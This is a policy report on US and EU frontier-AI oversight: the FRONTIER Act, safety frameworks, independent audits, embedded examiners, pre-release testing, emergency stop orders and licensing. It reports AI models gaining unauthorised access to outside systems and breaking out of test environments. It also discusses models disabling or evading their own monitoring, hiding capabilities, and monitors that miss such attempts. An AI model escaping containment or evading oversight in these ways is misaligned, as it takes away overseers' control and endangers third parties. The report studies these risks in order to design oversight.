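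The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, does not protect whistleblowers. It grew out of a June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, which did. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) presented protection from retaliation as one of that draft's main requirements. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public report an incident to the Commerce Department in confidence, but a company that found out an employee had done so could fire them. Americans for Responsible Innovation criticised the lack of whistleblower protection. Congress could easily restore the June text, or pass the separate AI Whistleblower Protection Act that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025.

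The bill could also weaken California's whistleblower protections indirectly. It would displace states' rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, but probably not their rules against retaliation. California protects disclosures on two grounds, a violation of SB 53 or a danger to the public. If federal law displaced most of SB 53's duties, employees would have far fewer violations to report and would have to rely mainly on the second ground.

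### Evidence on safety frameworks

A published framework is useful if outsiders can use it to predict what a company will do and to check later whether the company did it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) tested this on twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They drew up 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each company on all of them, giving quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores.

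Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it copied the best practice in the group on each criterion.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risks, such as security and safeguards | 21% | 54% |
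| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis of risks, including how much is acceptable | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could improve without new science. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior risk officer was zero. Analysis has the lowest ceiling, perhaps because nobody yet has good methods for estimating these risks. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification.

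The scores measure what companies wrote down, so a company with careful private practices and a short document would do badly. The standard is also demanding, since aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their methods. Some of the same researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit, helped to write the framework it comes from. The finding about wording doesn't depend on the exact scores. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. SB 53 can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, but a company that promised only to consider a pause can decide against one and still comply.

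Stelling and colleagues published the study in December 2025, a month before SB 53 took effect, so it can't show whether the law has improved the frameworks. The law may not improve them by itself, because a developer that promises more takes on more legal risk. The FRONTIER Act deals with this by having the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. SB 53 has the separate advantage of banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Even a company whose promises are so vague that they are hard to break would plainly violate this ban if it claimed to have run a test it never ran.

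The fullest look at SB 53 itself is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a November report by a group led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment. It treats the law as a way to gather evidence. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and the government checks their claims. The group calls SB 53 a critical first step, but concludes that California needs to build its capacity to evaluate models, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. The second recommendation fits the theft example well. The report is mainly guidance for officials and doesn't measure whether SB 53 has prevented any harm. Since finishing their work on it, one contributor has joined the California office that receives the incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

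AEI argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is persuasive for safety frameworks, since nobody yet knows the best practice and a rigid rule could lock in a poor one. It is less persuasive for theft reports, because a duty to report stolen weights to the government won't go out of date when training methods change.

### State laws and a national standard

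Congress can override state laws with a federal one, which lawyers call preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Jung (2026) recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that President Trump called for "one Federal Standard" that November and issued an order aimed at a national policy in December. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so supporters of preemption still need Congress to act, which Jung expects will take a bipartisan compromise.

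Supporters of a single national system mainly argue that fifty sets of state rules would slow companies down without making anyone safer. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte presents the FRONTIER Act as a way to prevent such a patchwork. The three existing state laws don't support this argument very well because they are so similar. A company could meet all three deadlines by filing within 72 hours. The argument is more convincing when applied to future state laws, which might define incidents or count compute in conflicting ways. A single system could also improve security, because each additional agency that holds details of a developer's weaknesses is another target for spies. The FRONTIER Act only partly solves that problem, because it lets every state attorney general sign up to receive the reports.

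Opponents answer that Congress has moved slowly while states have acted. The draft Great American AI Act would have barred states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models. In June 2026 Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the act would turn a floor on state AI legislation "into a federal ceiling" (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

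The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act narrowed the ban on state AI laws to those covering transparency, audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and apply their general laws, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new bill, according to Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to preempting state laws. A Senate draft reported in September would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

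On theft, the exchange would be a good one at first, because developers would have to report stolen weights within 72 hours whether or not anyone was hurt, which no state now requires. But states could not improve on the federal rules if those proved weak or out of date, and the preemption might outlast the duties that justify it. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report on their content moderation, because those parts probably violated the First Amendment by compelling speech. If a court struck down the FRONTIER Act's transparency duties for a similar reason, the ban on state rules could survive, because nothing in the bill ties the two together. Congress could prevent this by adding a sentence that ends the ban if the duties are struck down.

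In November 2026 Trahan proposed a federal minimum, which would set duties for the whole country and let states add to them. Every developer would have to report a theft within 72 hours, and California could still require reports from developers below the federal compute threshold. Companies object that the strictest state would in effect set the rule for everyone, because a developer can't easily train one model for California and another for Texas. This is a serious objection to state rules on how to build a model but a weak one to reporting rules, because a company that has already written one incident report can easily send a fuller version to a second office.

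## Independent audits and resident examiners

Reporting laws rely on developers to describe their own conduct, and a company may leave out whatever would embarrass it. Outside auditors can check its account by examining its records and models and interviewing its staff. How much they find depends on what the company is required to show them and on whether they can displease it without harm to themselves.

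### Three jobs called auditing

The word "audit" covers three jobs that need different kinds of access. A compliance audit checks whether a developer did what it promised in its safety framework. An adequacy assessment evaluates whether the framework would keep the risk low enough if the developer followed it. A model test measures what the model can do and how it behaves.

Suppose a framework promises that an employee will approve every training run that a model wants to start.

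| Job | Question | What the outsider needs |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit | Did an employee approve every run? | Complete logs, internal rules, interviews with staff |
| Adequacy assessment | Would the approval step stop a model that tried to get around it? | The full risk assessment and the evidence behind it, including failures |
| Model test | Does the model try to get around it? | Use of the model, including versions without safeguards, plus time and computing power |

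If the model started 2,000 runs in a year and 40 of them had no approval, an auditor who picks 50 runs at random has about a 64% chance of finding at least one of the 40. Checking 150 runs raises the chance to 96%. If the company picks which runs the auditor checks, the auditor may learn nothing.

A developer with a weak framework can easily pass a compliance audit because it has promised little. Model tests don't make up for this. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from GovAI, which researches AI governance, points out that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, while the risks depend on how developers use and govern the models internally. For example, a model that behaves well in a test may still have permission to change the developer's security settings.

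### Yearly audits and licensed verifiers

Illinois is the first state to require audits. From January 2028, large frontier developers there must hire an independent auditor every year. But the law sets no minimum standard for a company's framework, so an auditor can check whether the company followed it but has no legal test for whether it was good enough.

The FRONTIER Act would separate checking compliance from judging adequacy. Yearly audits of large developers would check compliance, and the developers would have to publish redacted reports. Very large developers would have to hire licensed private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to judge adequacy. The U.S. House of Representatives text defines an IVO's assessment as a review of the "adequacy" of the developer's framework, governance and risk monitoring. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the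 forum LessWrong, estimates that about five companies would need an IVO.

According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, an IVO could see unredacted records and assessments at any time. If it found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then issue an emergency order. The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if the model could materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or a loss of control.

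The 72 hours begin only when the IVO makes its determination, so an IVO that is reluctant to upset its client can delay the deadline by continuing to study the problem. An IVO also has no duty to refer a serious weakness that isn't yet an imminent risk. For example, it might find that a developer's monitoring would miss half of a model's attempts to switch the monitoring off. The Office's summary mentions no automatic duty to fix this, so the finding might lead only to a critical report.

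### The White House accord

Six companies have promised audits without a law requiring them. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and technology executives signed an accord on voluntary safety standards, which include independent audits and protections against models gaining unauthorized access to systems. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

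The accord set no dates, but in early December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are each to hire an external auditor by December 31 and have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by January 31, 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). They also aim to have an independent committee of their boards review compliance by then. They set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

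On this schedule, a company may hire its auditor a month before it has standards for the auditor to apply. Each company also sets its own internal standards, so two companies could pass their audits with very different safeguards. The accord has no legal force, although a company that dropped out soon after a public signing would embarrass itself and annoy the President. That pressure may be enough to make companies hire auditors, but it is unlikely to make them give auditors access to anything they badly want to hide.

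Companies can give outside evaluators less access than they voluntarily promised, as OpenAI appears to have done. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give embedded outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to it. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge on September 12. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised.

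OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, found this claim plausible and praised the choice of assessors, but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's earlier pledge. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups had warned that voluntary commitments go only as far as companies allow, and argued that audits must be mandatory and independent.

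### What METR could and could not see

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report under two sets of terms. The report covers the models Anthropic had on July 15. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a guide on LessWrong, describes the report as a 186-page document about the dangers of misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend), automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons.

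Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its conclusion about misalignment on several claims. For example, it argues that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably reduce the harm from more limited kinds.

In October, METR published its review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they assessed whether the argument was adequate but did not test the models or check the company's logs. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. METR made small changes after Anthropic's comments but did not alter its conclusions.

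METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low. It attributed the low risk more to the models' limited capabilities than to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, so this reassurance will weaken as models improve. METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

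The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and they led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have formed too favourable a view, even if every sentence in it was true. Anthropic may have had good reason to withhold the examples, since a list of what its monitors miss could help an attacker. A strong argument for outside review is that the reviewer can report the conclusion without revealing the details.

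METR could not establish from the document alone whether the internal report was accurate or complete. A reviewer needs the underlying records for that, and an episode at Anthropic suggests why they matter. In July the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems during tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts, but its automated search missed some. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff noticed the missing transcripts in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth incident in them. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Anthropic might have missed the fourth incident if it hadn't been preparing records for an outsider.

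In November METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), this time with access to a private version of the risk report and extensive non-public data. METR again agreed that the risk was low, but considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The two reviews covered different dangers, so the better access may not explain the disagreement.

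The publication terms had improved too. METR could reveal whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information. Under the October terms, Anthropic could have blocked the whole review. It didn't, but when a company has a veto, readers see only the reviews it allows. A law could give evaluators the right to announce that a company has blocked a completed review.

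### Auditors who depend on their clients

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally have a conflict of interest.

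The October review, published a month later, counts against part of this criticism, because METR found serious fault with Anthropic's report even though Anthropic could have vetoed publication. But Gyges is right about authority, since a company that dislikes such a review can invite a more lenient reviewer next year.

Being paid by the company it audits can make an auditor even more dependent on that company. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from the energy company Enron for auditing and $27 million for other services, and it approved accounts that hid Enron's debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect auditors' work, but companies still pay their own auditors. In 2023 the board's inspectors found that auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinions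 in 46% of the audits examined, although the inspectors tend to choose riskier audits.

AI verifiers could depend on their clients even more than accountants do. A large accounting firm has thousands of clients and can survive losing one. If three IVOs shared the five or so companies in the FRONTIER Act's top tier, each would have one or two clients, so losing one would cost it about half or all of its income.

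The government could reduce this dependence by choosing the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit. For a random group of factories, Esther Duflo and three other economists assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had some of their readings rechecked. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The effect might be smaller for AI, because an opinion about a safety framework is harder to recheck than a pollution reading.

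The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, has each developer hire its own IVO and relies on licensing and a yearly report by GAO, Congress's auditor, to protect IVOs' independence. The changes Trahan proposed in November 2026 covered evaluators' access and having the government assign evaluators to companies. Assignment seems more important than access, because an IVO that fears losing its client may not use all the access it has.

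Supporters of a private market think competition can help. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, wants competing verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes", according to *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office. He argues that they can adapt faster than fixed rules. But catastrophes are too rare to show which verifiers are good. Suppose a careless verifier's client has a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year and a careful verifier's client has a 0.1% chance. After ten years, the careless verifier has a 90% chance of a clean record, against 99% for the careful one. Smaller incidents would reveal more if companies had to report them.

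### Federal examiners inside the company

Government examiners don't depend on fees from the companies they inspect. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned policy paper from November 2026, proposes stationing a team of federal examiners in each company that develops the most advanced models. The proposal is modeled on the supervision of large banks and nuclear plants, and on the Pentagon's practice of placing staff in weapons factories. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models, and would test whether the safeguards suited each model's risks and protected it from theft and misuse. They would deal only with national security, not content moderation or business decisions.

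Resident examiners can learn about a model long before its developer has to report it. In a scenario from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a company notifies the government 45 days before it starts using a new model internally, but the examiners in its offices have known about the model for months. Specialists from a national laboratory then come to test it. They test for the same danger at every company, so they can tell when one developer's safeguards are unusually weak. The resident examiners use their knowledge of the company to help with compliance audits and adequacy assessments.

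Experience in other industries gives some reasons for caution. Examiners who work beside the same people for years may start to see things the company's way, which is why the US nuclear regulator limits its resident inspectors to seven years at one site. Examiners may also notice a problem without forcing the company to fix it. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, Federal Reserve supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it.

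Federal examiners also answer to the government of the day. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISSI, is supposed to be an independent division of the department, but according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials were reporting informally to a White House office after being asked to. If examiners had the same relationship with the White House, a developer in a dispute with the administration, as Anthropic has been, could reasonably doubt that a bad report was about safety. Another developer might get a good report because the President liked its chief executive.

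An August blueprint from ARI (2026) would begin with government examiners and let accredited private verifiers assist them only once the market for verifiers was robust enough to resist pressure to serve the industry's interests. This order deals well with private verifiers' dependence on their clients, but it does nothing about political pressure on government examiners. Having private evaluators work alongside federal examiners from the beginning would make it harder for either to bury or exaggerate a finding.

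### Finding qualified people

All these designs need people who understand frontier models and don't work for the companies that build them. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a close reading of OpenAI's June proposal for a federal law, Khan (2026) objects that the necessary evaluation methods and a pool of certified assessors do not yet exist. The EU's Code of Practice allows for this shortage by letting a company go ahead without a qualified outside evaluator if it searched early and found none.

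Ten examiners at each of six companies, plus three specialist testing teams of 15, would come to only 105 people. They would be hard to recruit because most suitable candidates could earn far more at the companies under examination. The national laboratory in the Americans for Responsible Innovation scenario has special authority over hiring and pay for this reason.

Separating the three jobs would also help. An ordinary security auditor can check whether employees approved 150 training runs without knowing how to train a model. The scarce experts could then spend their time on adequacy assessments and model tests.

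### Deciding what is safe enough

An auditor also needs a standard to judge against. Under the FRONTIER Act, IVOs judge whether a developer has reduced risk enough for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings $40 billion of benefits a year and might cause a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The model passes if the yearly chance of the catastrophe is 1%, because the expected harm is $10 billion, but fails if the chance is 10%, because the expected harm is $100 billion. Nobody can yet reliably estimate such chances to within a factor of ten, so two honest IVOs could reach opposite conclusions. The test also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous, even if the people it endangers get little of the benefit.

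*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes that government agencies publish a scale of hazard levels within six months, with safeguards for each level. The scale would be based on the Energy Department's nuclear hazard categories and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Six months seems optimistic, since those systems rest on decades of experience with materials that change much less than AI does. But even a rough scale would let examiners apply the same rules to every company.

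Evaluators can do useful work before anyone agrees on such a scale. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they test a developer's specific safety claims and report the results publicly. For example, a developer might claim that its monitoring catches at least 95% of a model's attempts to disable logging. The evaluator could stage 200 attempts and count how many the monitoring caught. If it caught 170, or 85%, the claim would be false, even if people disagreed about what rate was acceptable.

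But a developer that chooses its own claims can avoid the difficult ones, so someone else should set a minimum list. GovAI recommends that embedded assessments cover at least the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, those agents' permissions and security controls, and the models' alignment. It also recommends that the assessments be continuous, with detailed public reports at least quarterly and a clear procedure for escalating serious concerns.

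### Access as a route for theft

Developers object that every outsider with access gives thieves another person to bribe or impersonate. Anthropic's Mythos Preview incident in April began with a contractor's access. Outside evaluators can also make mistakes that defeat a developer's precautions. All four incidents Anthropic disclosed happened in tests built by the same outside partner, where a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet.

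The added risk depends heavily on what the examiners can access. If 1,000 employees already have access to sensitive research, adding ten examiners increases that number by 1%. If only 50 people can copy the weights, letting ten examiners do so increases that number by 20%. Examiners rarely need to copy the weights. They can test a model through an interface, and developers can run more intrusive experiments for them on company machines.

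GovAI argues that embedded assessments allow deeper access under stronger security controls. Evaluators who use the developer's computers in its own offices don't have to take documents away. An IVO that kept its clients' records on its own network would hold details of several leading developers' weaknesses, perhaps with poorer protection than any of the developers had. Its licence could require it to meet the same security level as its clients.

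An examiner who learns a valuable training method will still know it after moving to a rival developer. Companies could withhold their most valuable methods unless an examiner showed a need to see them, and regulators could impose a waiting period before an examiner took a job at another developer. But a waiting period would make it harder to recruit examiners, and there are already too few candidates.

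Examiners can also make theft less likely. They may find a forgotten copy of the weights, or a contractor whose access should have ended months ago, and they have less reason than the company's own managers to delay a fix until after the next release.

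## Government testing before release, licences and orders to stop

Only a government can order a developer to stop using a model that an auditor has found to be dangerous. Governments have or are considering powers that range from asking to test a model to forbidding anyone to train one without a licence. The US federal government has no power designed for this purpose and relies mostly on companies' cooperation, although in June 2026 it used export law to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market.

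A month later, during an internal test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's models broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's network. OpenAI had not yet released one of the models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Many of the proposals for stronger powers followed this incident.

### Testing by invitation

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, invites developers to let the government test their most capable models early. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified benchmarks for hacking ability. A developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies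 that run critical infrastructure. The developer may also help officials choose those partners.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public release. If the partners spend a month using it to fix their own systems, officials will have had up to 60 days with it by then. Keeping the benchmarks secret stops developers from training a model to do well or badly on them, but also prevents outsiders from judging whether the tests are any good.

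The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so officials can't cite the order as grounds for blocking a release. But they keep their powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic ten days later.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies several ways the scheme could miss a dangerous model. A major developer might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short. Coverage also depends only on hacking ability, so the order would leave out a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing biological viruses. The order provides no new money for the testing. In August five Democratic senators were still asking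 the administration who evaluates the models, whether outside experts could take part, and how a company could contest a decision (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

Even without a new law, the government could give companies a stronger reason to agree to testing. Americans for Responsible Innovation has urged it to give contracts only to companies whose models pass a security review, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. This would work well on companies that sell a lot to the government, but a laboratory that sells nothing could ignore it.

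### Testing by law

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed two bills that would make government access to AI models compulsory. The first, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, dates from July. It would require developers to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including the weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release. The bill defines a frontier model by what it can do, or could do after modification, and a new board would work out how to measure this.

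Testers can learn much more with access to a model's weights than through a chat window. They can train away the model's refusals and see what a thief could get from it. But if the NSA kept its own copy of the weights, thieves could try to steal that copy too, and the Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about models could attract attackers. The bill requires only "access", so the agency could perhaps test the model on the developer's machines.

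The July bill gives the government information but no power to block a release. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* points out that the bill doesn't require developers to get approval before release or to fix problems. If the NSA found that a model could shut down a water system, it could offer voluntary guidance, but the developer could still release the model on schedule.

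The penalty is also weak. The minimum fine is $100,000 a day, or $36.5 million a year, which is about 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $30 billion. A developer that skips the test pays nothing if it withdraws the model and hands it over within seven days of a warning. That is reasonable for a model on the developer's own servers, but it makes little sense for an open-weight model, which the developer can't withdraw.

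Warner's second bill is stronger. It would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026). Developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. On September 29, 2026, Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. Warner promised to keep pushing for the bill (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026).

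Cruz argued that the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with state AI laws. Brian Schatz, a Democratic co-sponsor, asked whether companies heading for the biggest stock-market listings in history would put safety ahead of their share price. Both men have a point, because the June order against Anthropic showed how much the department could do without explaining itself, and companies have billions of dollars at stake in their release dates. A law could address both concerns by letting the board set standards and a court review how it applies them.

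Other senators have wanted to go at least as far. The American AI Security Act, introduced on September 18, would make NSA review mandatory, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). In a newspaper article on the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called for compulsory tests before release. He and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had already been pressing for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Cruz, meanwhile, was negotiating with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled and that no committee would act before the November election. A draft from Senate negotiators that month included a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models,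 according to Stan.

### Orders to stop a particular model

Under a system of emergency orders, companies can release models without permission, but the government can step in when one turns out to be dangerous. The FRONTIER Act contains the most detailed version. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

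The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only by making a fresh finding. Every order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it.

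Suppose the Secretary issues a provisional order on March 3 because a developer's internal model has been disabling its own monitoring. The order expires on April 17. If the Secretary replaces it that day with a final order, the shutdown can last until July 16, 135 days in all. Meanwhile, the developer can ask for an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to the federal district court in Washington. Disobeying the order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful disobedience would be a crime.

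Anthropic had almost none of these protections in June. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) said the government had used questionable powers without due process for the company, and called this a serious problem that Congress should fix as soon as possible. The FRONTIER Act would help by making its procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. However, officials could still try to restrict a model for a different reason. The June letter cited the danger that foreign military intelligence would get the models, and a future Secretary might argue that this is a separate ground.

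The bill's central term, "imminent catastrophic risk", is also broader than it sounds, because the U.S. House of Representatives text defines it as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A model that exists today and might help someone build a biological weapon in three years arguably poses a present risk. A Secretary could therefore apply the term to almost any catastrophic risk, imminent or not. However, the power would not cover a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

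The "kill switch" bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require developers of the most powerful models to build in a way to shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order developers to use it in an emergency. The department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers. A company without a working switch could have to pay up to $2 million a day. The two bills fit together quite well, since a developer needs a way to shut down its model to obey an order to stop.

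The European Commission's AI Office has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test a model through an interface or by examining its source code, and require a provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or require the provider to withdraw or recall it.

| | FRONTIER Act | Kill switch bill | EU AI Act |
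|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Bill | Bill | In force |
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Department of Homeland Security | European Commission |
| When | Imminent catastrophic risk | Certain emergencies, including loss of control | Where "necessary and appropriate" |
| What the order can do | Restrict development, release or internal use | Shut down or limit a model | Restrict sale, or withdraw or recall a model |
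| Maximum penalty for disobeying | $10 million per violation per day, and criminal charges if wilful | $20 million a day | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU lets officials act in the widest range of circumstances, but their power to restrict, withdraw or recall models applies to those on the market. The American bills would give officials more power over what happens inside the company. The UK created what is now its AI Security Institute in 2023 to test frontier models, but gave it no legal power to make companies provide them.

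A developer ordered to shut down a model can only shut down the copies it controls. If the model or a thief has copied the weights to someone else's servers, switching off the original doesn't stop the copy. An emergency power is therefore most useful while the model is still on the developer's own machines, which is also when officials are least likely to know about it.

### Permission before training or release

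Under a licensing system, a developer needs the government's approval before it trains or releases a model. The idea attracted attention in May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Anderljung and colleagues then argued, in a paper on frontier AI regulation, that ordinary supervision punishes a company only after it breaks a rule, which may be too late if one release can cause a disaster. They considered licences for both training and release, but thought that requiring them for the models of 2023 might be out of proportion to the danger. In September 2023, Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a licensing body.

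In December 2024 Mitt Romney and four other senators turned part of this into a bill, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). The group included Republicans, Democrats and one independent. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, whether general-purpose or built for fields such as biology. A new office in the Commerce Department would have dealt only with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks.

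A developer would have had to follow the office's standards for testing during training and government standards for protecting its weights. Before release, it would have run an evaluation designed by the office and submitted the results. Officials could then have reviewed the model using a standard scoring guide, and would have had 90 days to finish. If they decided the developer had not done enough about one of the listed risks, they could have forbidden the release. Anyone who knowingly released a forbidden model would have faced up to ten years in prison.

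This was more a veto than a licence, because officials didn't have to review every model and a developer that heard nothing could go ahead. The bill also didn't expressly require a developer to wait during a review, although the Commerce Department could have set timelines by regulation. A developer that lost could ask for a second review and then appeal to the Secretary, each with another 90-day limit. In sequence, the three stages could take about nine months, by which time anyone might be able to download an equally good model.

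The test used a questionable baseline. Officials would have compared a model's dangers with what a person could do without any covered frontier model. If three rival models above the threshold could already help someone find a certain software flaw, the baseline would exclude them, and officials could forbid a fourth model for offering the same help. A better baseline would include every model that is already public.

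The bill lapsed within weeks, when that Congress ended. Its closest recent successor, the ATOMIC Act from Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, would do much less. KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026) reports that Energy Department laboratories would test large developers' models before public release for nuclear risks such as help with building a weapon, disclosure of secret nuclear data, and scheming that involves nuclear facilities. A member of Maloy's staff called it research and said, "That's not putting guardrails on it."

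So the main proposals have moved away from licensing even as models have become more capable. A complete licensing system could require something like the following, which combines parts of these proposals and adds a stage they leave out.

| Stage | What the developer would show | What officials could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Before a large training run | Planned compute, security for the weights, tests to run during training, results that would make it stop | The training run |
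| Before risky internal use | Test results so far, the model's permissions, evidence that monitoring works | Particular permissions, such as starting training runs alone |
| Before release | Tests for dangerous abilities, with and without safeguards, and a plan for incidents | The release, or release to some customers |

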